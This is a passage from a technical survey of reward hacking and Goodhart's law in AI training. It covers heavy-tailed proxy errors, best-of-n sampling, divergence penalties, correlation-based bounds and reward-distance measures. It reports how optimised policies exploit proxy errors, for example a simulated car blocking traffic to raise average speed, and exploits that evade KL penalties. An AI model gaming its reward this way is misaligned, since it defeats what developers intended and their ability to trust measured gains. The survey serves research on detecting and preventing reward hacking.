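The proof divides the possible values of G into ranges. For ordinary values of G, the tail of ξ is so flat that an error of t − g is about as likely as an error of t, so passing the threshold reveals almost nothing about g. Values of G close to t can pass without a large error, but they are much rarer than errors of that size. Reaching t through a moderately large G and a moderately large ξ is also less likely than reaching it through one extreme error. Extremely negative values of G hardly matter, since they require an even larger error.

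Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of G among the selected options grows without limit if G has no upper limit and the tail of ξ falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does.

Papers name these outcomes differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, classify cases mainly by the limit of the average goal. They call Goodhart's law benign if the correlation among the selected options vanishes but the goal still approaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "benign" only for goals with a heavier tail than the error. The table compares the 2024 terms of El-Mhamdi and Hoang with the 2025 terms for independent errors.

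| Goal and error | Average of G under strong selection | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Uniform goal, exponential error | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform goal, power-law error | Rises, then returns to its starting value | Strong | Weak |
| Both power laws, goal's tail thicker | Rises without limit | None | None |

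### When the error depends on the true value

For most real proxies, the error is unlikely to be independent of true quality. A reward model is usually accurate on answers like those it was trained on and wrong on particular kinds of answers, such as confident nonsense, whose typical quality differs from that of other answers. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence "seems to be violated in practice". The three-answer example violates it too, since its scores are too low for A and B and too high for C, the worst answer. The harm in that example comes entirely from the dependence, because the scores are bounded and there is no heavy tail.

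Light tails offer much less protection when the error depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal G is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 when G lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This proxy is unbiased at every value of G, and it is more accurate for excellent options than it would be with an independent error. But a very high score almost always comes from an option in the middle band, because only those options have errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average G of the options kept tends to 0 as the cutoff rises. A direct calculation gives 1, since options near the top of the band need the smallest errors to reach the cutoff. Their point still holds, because making the error smaller for the best options keeps the average bounded, whereas with an independent error of variance 4 it would grow without limit.

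The 2024 paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang contains a worst case of this sort. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G, but its tail is thicker where G is lower. Selecting for M then drives the average of G to minus infinity. Checking the bias and error variance at each value of G would not distinguish this proxy from a harmless one.

They also simulate a recommender system whose user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has shown before. The proxy underestimates how fast the taste drifts. Across 100,000 random settings of the system, proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score reaches 61,099 on the proxy but only 986 on the goal, while another setting reaches 56,539 on the goal. The simulation is a toy model, but it shows how the gap between proxy and goal can be much larger in some settings than in others when the proxy models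 a feedback loop badly.

Majka and El-Mhamdi set out to remove the independence assumption, in what Majka and El-Mhamdi presented as a workshop poster, and they work through two forms of dependence. In the first, G and ξ are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. The average goal among options with M > m is then approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

which rises with m whenever G varies more than ξ. Dependence changes the slope and leaves the outcome benign. This adds less than it may seem to, because the numerator a + c is simply the covariance of G and M. The formula "ρ times the mean score" holds for any jointly normal pair, whether or not the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

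In the other case, G has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and options with a low G tend to have large errors, so that the error overall follows a power law with density proportional to x⁻ᵇ. The average G among options with M > m then falls roughly as 1/mᵇ⁻¹ towards zero, the lowest possible value of G. If the error were independent of G, the average would instead return to its value before selection. A thinner tail (a larger b) makes the fall steeper, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a low G. Doubling the threshold m divides the average by four when b = 3 and by eight when b = 4.

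The paper therefore answers the objection only in part. It shows with two examples that when the error depends on the goal, selection can do harm instead of merely failing to help. But it doesn't give a general theory, and it leaves open the case where both goal and error are heavy-tailed. Nobody has yet described a broad and realistic class of dependent errors for which selection is safe.

### Best-of-n sampling

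Developers often select a chatbot's answers with best-of-n sampling. They draw n answers from the reference policy, score them all and keep the one with the highest M. This resembles keeping the top 1/n of answers and requires no training.

OpenAI, in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, uses the KL divergence from the reference policy as the measure of how much optimisation has taken place. For best-of-n the usual formula is

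KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation replaces each score with its percentile u, which is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The highest of n percentiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density. The formula follows because the average of ln u under this density is −1/n. The divergence grows only logarithmically with n, so best-of-n suits mild optimisation. OpenAI notes that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per question.

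The derivation assumes that no two samples are identical. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the true divergence. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is small, as it may be for long texts.

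With three possible answers the exact probabilities are easy to find. The policy gives B only if all n samples are B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. It avoids C only if no sample is C, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. The average true value is therefore

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| n | Chance of giving C | Average M | Average G | Exact KL (nats) | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.552 | 0.748 | 0 | 0 |
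| 5 | 5% | 0.617 | 0.867 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.623 | 0.826 | 0.85 | 1.84 |
| 37 | 31% | 0.626 | 0.745 | 1.29 | 2.64 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.633 | 0.583 | 2.52 | 3.62 |

The average true value peaks at n = 5. Up to that point, extra samples mainly replace B with A, and afterwards they mainly replace A with C. From n = 37, the average true value is lower than with no selection, and it approaches 0.4 as n grows further. The average proxy score rises throughout, as it does in training with a KL penalty.

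An analyst with gold labels can estimate this curve for every n from one sample by averaging over all subsets of size n. But if the labelled answers happen to include no C, the estimated curve rises to 0.9 and stays there.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the point beyond which more optimisation lowers the true reward the "hacking threshold". They compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. According to their main theorem, the average true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, which would make the best n easy to search for. As worded, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the reference policy in our example also gave, once in a million answers,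 a perfect answer with the highest score of all. The average true reward would rise, fall towards 0.4 and then rise again once n reached the millions. The theorem's conclusion is safe to assume if the true value, as a function of the score, changes direction at most once, as it does in our original example.

Best-of-n has a built-in safeguard because it can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. At n = 5, for instance, C can appear in at most 5% of replies. A policy trained with a KL penalty has no such limit.

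### Why a KL penalty fails against heavy-tailed errors

Training with a KL penalty multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(M/λ), which in the additive model equals exp(G/λ) · exp(ξ/λ). If ξ is independent of G, the ξ factor doesn't change the distribution of G, so the chatbot's true quality is the same as if the developers had trained on G itself with the same λ. This holds as long as the average of exp(ξ/λ) under the reference policy is finite, as it is for normal errors at every λ. For light-tailed, independent errors, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

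For a heavy-tailed error the average of exp(ξ/λ) is infinite however large λ is, and the training problem has no solution. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an average score as high as we like with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. They construct it by taking the outputs with scores above a high threshold t and raising their total probability to c/t. Each of these outputs scores at least t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

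(c/t) · ln(1/P(M > t)),

where P is the probability under the reference policy. For a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost vanishes as t increases.

If a base policy's scores M follow P(M > t) = 1/t³, its average score is 1.5. A policy that puts 1% of its outputs above t = 1,000 raises the average to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. A policy that puts 0.01% of its outputs above t = 100,000 achieves the same gain with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If the tail were exponential, with P(M > t) = e⁻ᵗ, using the same shares and thresholds would raise the average by about 10 in each case, with a divergence of about 10 nats.

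The construction carries over to language models because a model builds its text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some policy. If G is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence has almost the same average true value as the reference policy. The developers would see a very high reward and a reassuringly small divergence, but the chatbot would be hardly any better than before.

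This can't happen with light-tailed scores. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the tails of the reward under the reference policy limit the possible gain for a given KL divergence, whatever the training algorithm. For a normally distributed score, the largest possible gain is √(2 · KL) standard deviations, so a KL divergence of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations.

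The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow during training, which could still allow real improvement. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence fixed. In their informal model, a system can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error and how extreme the exploited errors are. When the tail is heavy, exploiting more extreme errors adds the most reward for a given divergence, so the system sacrifices quality to do so.

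Replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of higher order, which weighs large probability ratios more heavily, can close the gap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study this penalty in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. For the two policies above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 and 16.1 nats, so it rises as the exploited outputs become rarer. The order-2 divergence is a function of the chi-squared divergence, for which there is also a bound on the true loss. The paper's guarantees cover tails of the form exp(−xᶿ), which include many heavy tails but no power laws. Under such tails, the average score from best-of-n grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with adversarial token sequences, the higher-order penalties kept proxy and gold rewards in better agreement than KL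 did.

Developers can also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that this may create a new error when the true objective is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to estimate how slowly a power-law tail falls. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous,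 with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The chatbot's texts are the more relevant test because developers start from a chatbot, not random tokens.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. That is a large divergence for a small gain, unlike the exploits in the theorem, which need little divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and results from two small models from 2023 can't settle how later reward models behave.

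*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail separately for each prompt and adapts the selection rule to it. The method behaves much like best-of-n when the tail is light and stays closer to the reference policy when it is heavy. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. Because they rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, their "heavy tail" means that many candidates score near the maximum, which differs from the definition in the theorems above.

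These tests look at the tail of M because measuring the tail of ξ would require gold labels for extreme outputs. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed M is strong evidence for a light-tailed error, since a heavy-tailed error could produce a light-tailed M only if another heavy tail cancelled it. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the true reward declines under heavy optimization against small reward models. The theorems rule out such a decline if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely explanation, with the largest errors occurring in outputs that also have features people dislike. They leave open that the reward models in that study had heavy tails.

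## Does a correlation measured under one policy say anything about another policy?

Optimising a proxy changes the policy, but developers usually have gold labels only for the old one. The theorems on selection address this by making assumptions about the tails of the error and its independence from the true value, which are hard to check. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy to derive a lower bound on the true reward of any other policy. The bound weakens as the new policy moves away from the reference policy.

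### Occupancy measures

A chatbot that answers one question makes a single choice. A controller for cars or insulin pumps acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situations it meets later. Reinforcement learning describes such a task with states s, which are the possible situations, and actions a. A policy's occupancy measure μ is the share of time the policy spends in each state taking each action:

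μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t).

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. The shares sum to one, so they form a distribution, and a policy's average reward is the average of the reward over this distribution. For a chatbot with a single prompt, the occupancy measure is the probability of each answer.

Small changes in behaviour can produce large changes in occupancy. Suppose a policy starts in a good state and has a 1% chance at each step of falling permanently into a bad state. A new policy doubles that chance to 2%. The KL divergence between their action distributions in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted share of time spent there drops from 50% to 34%. Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of construction to show that, for any penalty on action differences based on KL, chi-squared or a related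 divergence, there is a task in which some policy improves the penalised score but earns less true reward.

### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues call M an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with G under the reference policy's occupancy measure is r, with r above zero. This definition rules out clearly bad proxies such as M = −G, but it still allows M and G to differ by any amount in states that the reference policy rarely visits.

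A learned reward model meets the definition if it predicts G well on the reference policy's data. Suppose its mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of G. The best linear fit to G based on the model's score has no more error than the score itself, so r is at least √(1 − ε), and therefore at least 1 − ε.

They define reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the reference policy's level after optimising for M. The developers would then have done better to keep the reference policy. In the three-answer example, always giving C is reward hacking, and so is best-of-n sampling with n of 37 or more. A policy that raises true reward slightly when a much larger gain was possible is not reward hacking by this definition, although its regret may be high.

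### The chi-squared bound

Measure the gain in M in units of σ_M and the gain in G in units of σ_G, the standard deviations under the reference policy. The bound is then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure, μ, and the reference policy's, μ₀. It equals the average of (μ/μ₀ − 1)² under μ₀.

To derive the bound, write m and g for the standardised proxy and true reward, each with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Split the proxy into two parts:

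m = r · g + e.

Under the reference policy, the remainder e has mean 0, no correlation with g and variance 1 − r². Averaging both sides under the new policy gives

true gain = (proxy gain − average of e) / r,

so we only need to know how large the average of e can become. Since e averages zero under the reference policy, its average under the new one is

Σ (μ − μ₀) · e = Σ [√μ₀ · e] · [(μ − μ₀)/√μ₀].

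By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. The first sum of squares is the variance of e, which is 1 − r², and the second is χ². The average of e is therefore at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), which proves the bound.

The proof's only assumption about tails is that the variances are finite, and the error may depend on the true value in any way. The proof also requires the reference policy to visit every state and action that the new policy visits, because otherwise χ² is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

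### The bound in the three-answer example

In the three-answer example, r is 0.937, so √(1 − r²) is 0.35. Always giving A makes A twice as likely, so χ² = 1. Always giving C makes C a hundred times as likely, so χ² = 99. The table also includes the two policies trained with a KL penalty.

| Policy | χ² | Proxy gain | Lower bound on true gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0.97 | +0.67 | +0.99 |
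| KL penalty, λ = 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.97 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.005 | 26.7 | 1.12 | −0.73 | −0.71 |
| Always C | 99 | 1.26 | −2.37 | −2.27 |

The same correlation of 0.937 guarantees an improvement of two-thirds of a standard deviation near the reference policy, but only that the loss will not exceed 2.37 standard deviations far from it. The four policies have similar proxy gains, so the guarantees differ almost entirely because of χ².

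The bound also suggests a training objective. Multiplying it by r · σ_M and dropping constants gives

average of M − σ_M · √(1 − r²) · √χ²,

so the correlation determines the strength of the penalty. In our example, the policy that maximises this objective gives A 97% of the time and C 3% of the time, for an average true value of 0.886. No choice of λ in the KL-penalised training gets above 0.879.

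### How much of a gain can a correlation guarantee?

By the same inequality, the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². The bound is positive only if the proxy gain is more than √(1 − r²) times this maximum, which is 44% of it for r = 0.9, 87% for r = 0.5 and 95% for r = 0.3. With a weakly correlated proxy, the bound therefore guarantees a true gain only if the new policy raises the proxy score almost as much as possible for its distance from the reference policy.

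Best-of-n sampling becomes less efficient as n grows. For a continuous score, its chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. If the score is normally distributed and r = 0.9, best-of-10 raises the score by 1.54 standard deviations and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.71. Best-of-60 raises the score by 2.32, but a correlation of 0.9 is no longer enough to guarantee a true gain, and the true reward could fall. If the true reward and the score were jointly normal, the true gain at n = 60 would be 2.09.

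A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that every improvement is detectable. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r below 1, there is a task in which some policy improves both M and G, but the bound isn't positive for any policy. Part of the variation in their examples comes from states that the policy can't influence.

This matters for chatbots because they do not choose their prompts. Suppose 95% of the variance in both M and G comes from differences between prompts, such as easy and hard questions, and the other 5% comes from the answers. If the proxy ranks the answers to every prompt in exactly the wrong order, its overall correlation with G is still 0.90, even though any change in answers that raises M lowers G. The bound correctly does not certify an improvement here, but the 0.90 would be misleading on its own. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards fixes this,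 because it leaves the difference between two single-answer chatbots unchanged and gives the relevant correlation, which is −1.

### Experiments with four proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the theory in four realistic tasks:

- In a traffic simulator, the policy controls a few cars among human drivers. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy is average speed.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown. The proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
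- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin. The true reward measures health risk, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- For a chatbot, the proxy is a small reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.

The reference policies imitated a standard model of human driving in the traffic task, government strategies and hand-made lockdown rules in the pandemic task, and a conventional insulin controller in the blood sugar task. For the chatbot, the reference policy was a language model fine-tuned on example answers. In every task the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the reference policy, but plain optimisation of the proxy led to reward hacking. In the traffic task, for example, a controlled car stopped on the slip road and blocked the cars behind it, which let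 the motorway traffic go faster.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. The occupancy columns show the better of two versions, one based on states alone and the other on states and actions.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
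| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | same as on actions |

The results support occupancy measures more strongly than they support chi-squared. For blood glucose, penalising differences in actions gave slightly worse results than the reference policy, while penalising differences in occupancy cut the loss by about a third. The choice between KL and chi-squared made much less difference, and KL did better in the pandemic task. Chi-squared had its clearest advantage in a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes and can stand in a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. Chi-squared reached 9.17 there, compared with 7.62 for the best KL setting.

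For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalties on actions and occupancy are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. Chi-squared penalises the rare but extreme exploits that a KL penalty can miss. In the experiment, chi-squared did slightly better on average and was more reliable. A separate language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with the reference policy's. The chi-squared runs won 52% to 54% of comparisons. The KL runs won 12% to 54%, a wider range because one of the five had hacked the reward.

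Two features of the experiments make the methods look more practical than they are. The researchers chose each penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer could not do. This choice had a large effect in the traffic experiment, where weakening the chi-squared penalty by a factor of four lowered the true reward from −1,150 to −54,350. The chatbot's "true" reward was also a model, and the researchers did not train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

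Occupancy penalties are also harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. Its output estimates log(μ/μ₀). Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), uses this estimate to reduce the reward for states and actions that the new policy visits much more often than the old one does.

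### Optimising against every proxy of a given correlation

The chi-squared bound is valid but not the best possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. For each policy they find the reward in this set under which the policy does worst, and then they look for the policy whose worst case is best. In the same standardised units, the worst case is

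r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

This formula comes from splitting the true reward g, instead of the proxy m, into r · m plus a remainder. The proxy gain accounts for part of the distance between the two policies, so only the rest, χ² − (proxy gain)², can change the remainder's average.

The three-answer example shows why no better bound is possible without more information. Once we fix the scores, the correlation, and the mean and spread of G, only two sets of true values remain: the actual values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and another set of approximately 0.88, 0.60 and 1.46, under which C is by far the best answer. Always giving C therefore changes the average of G by either −2.27 or +4.63 standard deviations, and we can't determine which from the correlation. The worst-case formula gives −2.27, which matches the true change. For always giving A, it gives +0.83, compared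 with +0.67 from the first bound and a true gain of +0.99.

Both bounds become positive when the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) · √χ², so the newer formula guarantees a gain for the same policies as the older one, but it gives a better estimate of the size of that guaranteed gain.

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO in the same five environments. The max-min policies had better worst-case returns and remained competitive on the true reward. Better worst-case returns are partly to be expected, since the max-min method trains for the worst case and ORPO does not. In a fairer test, they evaluated the policies, without retraining, on 1,000 randomly drawn true rewards at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic environments, the max-min policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

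Part of the improvement came from better estimates of occupancy. The original ORPO trained its discriminator too little, so its policies still entered states that the reference policy never visited. More training made this much less common. But Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the estimated ratio that shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

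Another version of the method is for true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commute time. It shows which weights would hurt a policy most, and it avoids training the policy for implausible rewards. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included features that were missing during training.

### Regret bounds for best-of-n

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the regret of best-of-n under a proxy from the size of its errors instead of its correlation. Let δ be the largest error in any score, R the maximum reward, p_M the reference policy's probability of giving a top-scoring answer, and p_G its probability of giving a truly best answer. Then

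regret ≤ δ · (1/√p_M + 1/√p_G) + 2R · √(½ · ln(1 + (1/p_M − 1)/n)).

The second term vanishes as n grows, because best-of-n eventually finds the answer with the top score. The first term remains no matter how many samples one draws. It is large if the reference policy rarely gives either the top-scoring or the best answer.

The bound is very loose in the three-answer example. The theorem requires the highest proxy score to equal the maximum reward, so we add 0.26 to every score, which changes none of the choices. The largest error is then 0.5, for answer C, and the first term of the bound is 0.5 × (√100 + √2) ≈ 5.7, even though no policy's regret can exceed 0.5. The formula shows which quantities matter, but it would not help a developer choose n here.

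Aminian and colleagues also study a softer rule that selects among the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βM). Its regret bound replaces the largest error with a weighted average that gives large errors extra weight, and adds ln(1/p_G)/β. This bound can be smaller when a few errors are much larger than the rest, but a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller regret. In an experiment with a small language model and a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse for large n, and the softer rule reduced the decline. The experiment used a language model's judgments as the measure of true quality.

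### The reference policy must be good, and r must be known

Kwa, first author on *Catastrophic Goodhart*, cautions that the chi-squared bound helps only where the reference policy is already capable. If good behaviour is rare under the reference policy, a policy that behaves well is far from the reference policy, so its penalty is large.

If the probabilities in the three-answer example are changed to 1% for A, 98% for B and 1% for C, the correlation falls to 0.13 and always giving A has a chi-squared divergence of 99. The true gain from always giving A is 8.3 standard deviations, but the bound allows a loss of 26, so a developer who relied on it would stay with B. The method is therefore better suited to a chatbot that already gives good answers to most questions than to a system that must discover a new strategy.

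In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) study tasks without a high-performing reference policy. They train a policy on the proxy, ask people to compare its behaviour with the reference policy's, and learn a correction to the proxy from these comparisons. They then repeat the process with the corrected proxy. They first assume that the proxy's harmful errors are scores that are too high, as with answer C, and relax this assumption as training continues. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, their method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, it still requires new labels, which the correlation bound was meant to avoid.

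The bound also depends on r, which a developer has to estimate from gold labels. A developer who took r to be 0.99 instead of 0.937 would calculate a guaranteed gain of 0.40 standard deviations for the chatbot trained at λ = 0.005, but that chatbot actually loses 0.71. If the labelled sample contained no C, the estimated correlation would be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero, so training would select C.

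The experiments also don't settle which value of r to use. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, the best chi-squared penalty on occupancy was a fifth of σ_M, the strength that the theorem recommends for r ≈ 0.98. Liu and colleagues used r = 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 for the same three simulators, after searching for the value that gave the best worst-case return. These settings worked well, but they don't measure the correlation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. A lower value is safer, but if it is too low, the penalty can rule out the improvements that the developer wanted from the proxy.

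## Can a proxy reward be compared with the true one across all policies at once?

The guarantees so far start from a reference policy and weaken with distance from it. Another approach is to compare the two reward functions directly and bound the most true reward that a policy change could lose while raising the proxy. This bound would apply to every policy, including those for which there is no data. It requires a distance between reward functions that is small only when optimising M is safe. The size of M − G, the obvious candidate, doesn't have this property.

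### Different numbers, same policies

The size of the difference between a proxy reward M and the true reward G doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. If M is 1,000 times G, the two can differ greatly but still rank all policies in the same order. If M = −G and G never exceeds 0.001 in size, they hardly differ but rank the policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) reject the raw difference for this reason in *STARC*. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the order of policies unchanged.

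Tasks with several steps allow another harmless change, called potential shaping. The developer picks any number Φ(s) for each state and replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by

M(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The term γΦ(s′) at one step cancels against −Φ(s′) at the next, which counts for γ times as much. Over a long run only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the policy has no influence on that. In an example from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, a point on a line earns 1 for being close to the middle. A shaped version adds a term at every step for the change in the point's distance from the middle. The two functions look quite different but have the same best policies.

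Moving reward between the random outcomes of an action also leaves the order of policies unchanged, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. For example, giving 10 points for an outcome that occurs one time in ten has the same average as giving 1 point every time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite a proof that, in a given environment, two reward functions order all policies identically exactly when positive rescaling, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution can turn one into the other. Such functions are equivalent. For a single choice, as in the three-answer example, the only changes that preserve the order of policies are positive rescaling and adding a constant.

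### Unhackable proxies

A proxy might be safe to optimise without being equivalent to the true reward, for instance if it only leaves out some details. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If no such change exists, they are unhackable, and a developer could optimise the proxy in any way without losing true reward.

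Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, but it becomes hackable if the robot may also act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen, and the bedroom half the time, earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward.

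Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or if one gives every policy the same average. This is because an average reward is a weighted sum over the occupancy measure, so each reward defines a direction in the space of these measures along which its average rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some step raises one average and lowers the other. A small enough step in any direction leads to another possible policy if it starts from one that takes every action with nonzero probability. In the three-answer example, moving one percentage point of probability from A to C raises the average of M by 0.0002 and lowers that of G by 0.005.

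The problem remains even if we compare only policies with nearly the best proxy score, because there is still room for small steps in every direction. Comparing only finitely many policies avoids it. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it treats a loss of 0.005 the same as a disaster and policies that training would never reach the same as those it would find. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues call it "clearly too restrictive". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply the definition to only two policies, the reference policy and the newly trained one, and an imperfect proxy can pass that test.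 Since almost every proxy fails the test over all policies, a useful comparison has to measure how badly each one fails.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It has three steps.

First, remove any potential shaping. EPIC replaces M(s, a, s′) by

M(s, a, s′) + average of [γM(s′, A, S′) − M(s, A, S′) − γM(S, A, S′)],

where the analyst draws the states S and S′ and the action A independently from chosen distributions. If shaping had raised the reward for entering s′, it would have lowered the average reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, so the two effects cancel. The last term removes any constant.

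The second step is to standardise both rewards and compute their Pearson correlation ρ over a coverage distribution, which is a set of weights for the possible transitions. Rescaling either reward then doesn't change ρ.

The third step is to convert the correlation ρ into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC was meant to replace the usual test of a learned reward, which is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. That test takes a lot of computation, and a bad reward can pass it. If a reward correctly ranks answer A first but puts B and C in the wrong order, the trained policy still chooses A. If A later becomes unavailable, the policy chooses C, even though B is better. EPIC compares the rewards on all the answers, and its first step doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions,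 so the same distance applies to environments nobody has tried yet.

Gleave and colleagues back this with a bound. The true reward lost by using the best policy for M instead of the best policy for G is at most

16 · K · ‖G‖ · EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖G‖ is the overall size of the true reward and K is the largest factor by which either of the two best policies makes a transition more common than it is in the coverage distribution. The loss goes to zero as the distance does. The actual figures are hopeless, though. With 100 states, 4 actions and even coverage, K can be as high as 40,000, and with γ = 0.99 the number in front of ‖G‖ and the distance is then 64 million.

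In practice the distance predicted training results much better than this suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a maze in which a point has to move around a wall, trained a new policy on each, and measured the true return:

| How the reward was learned | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return after training |
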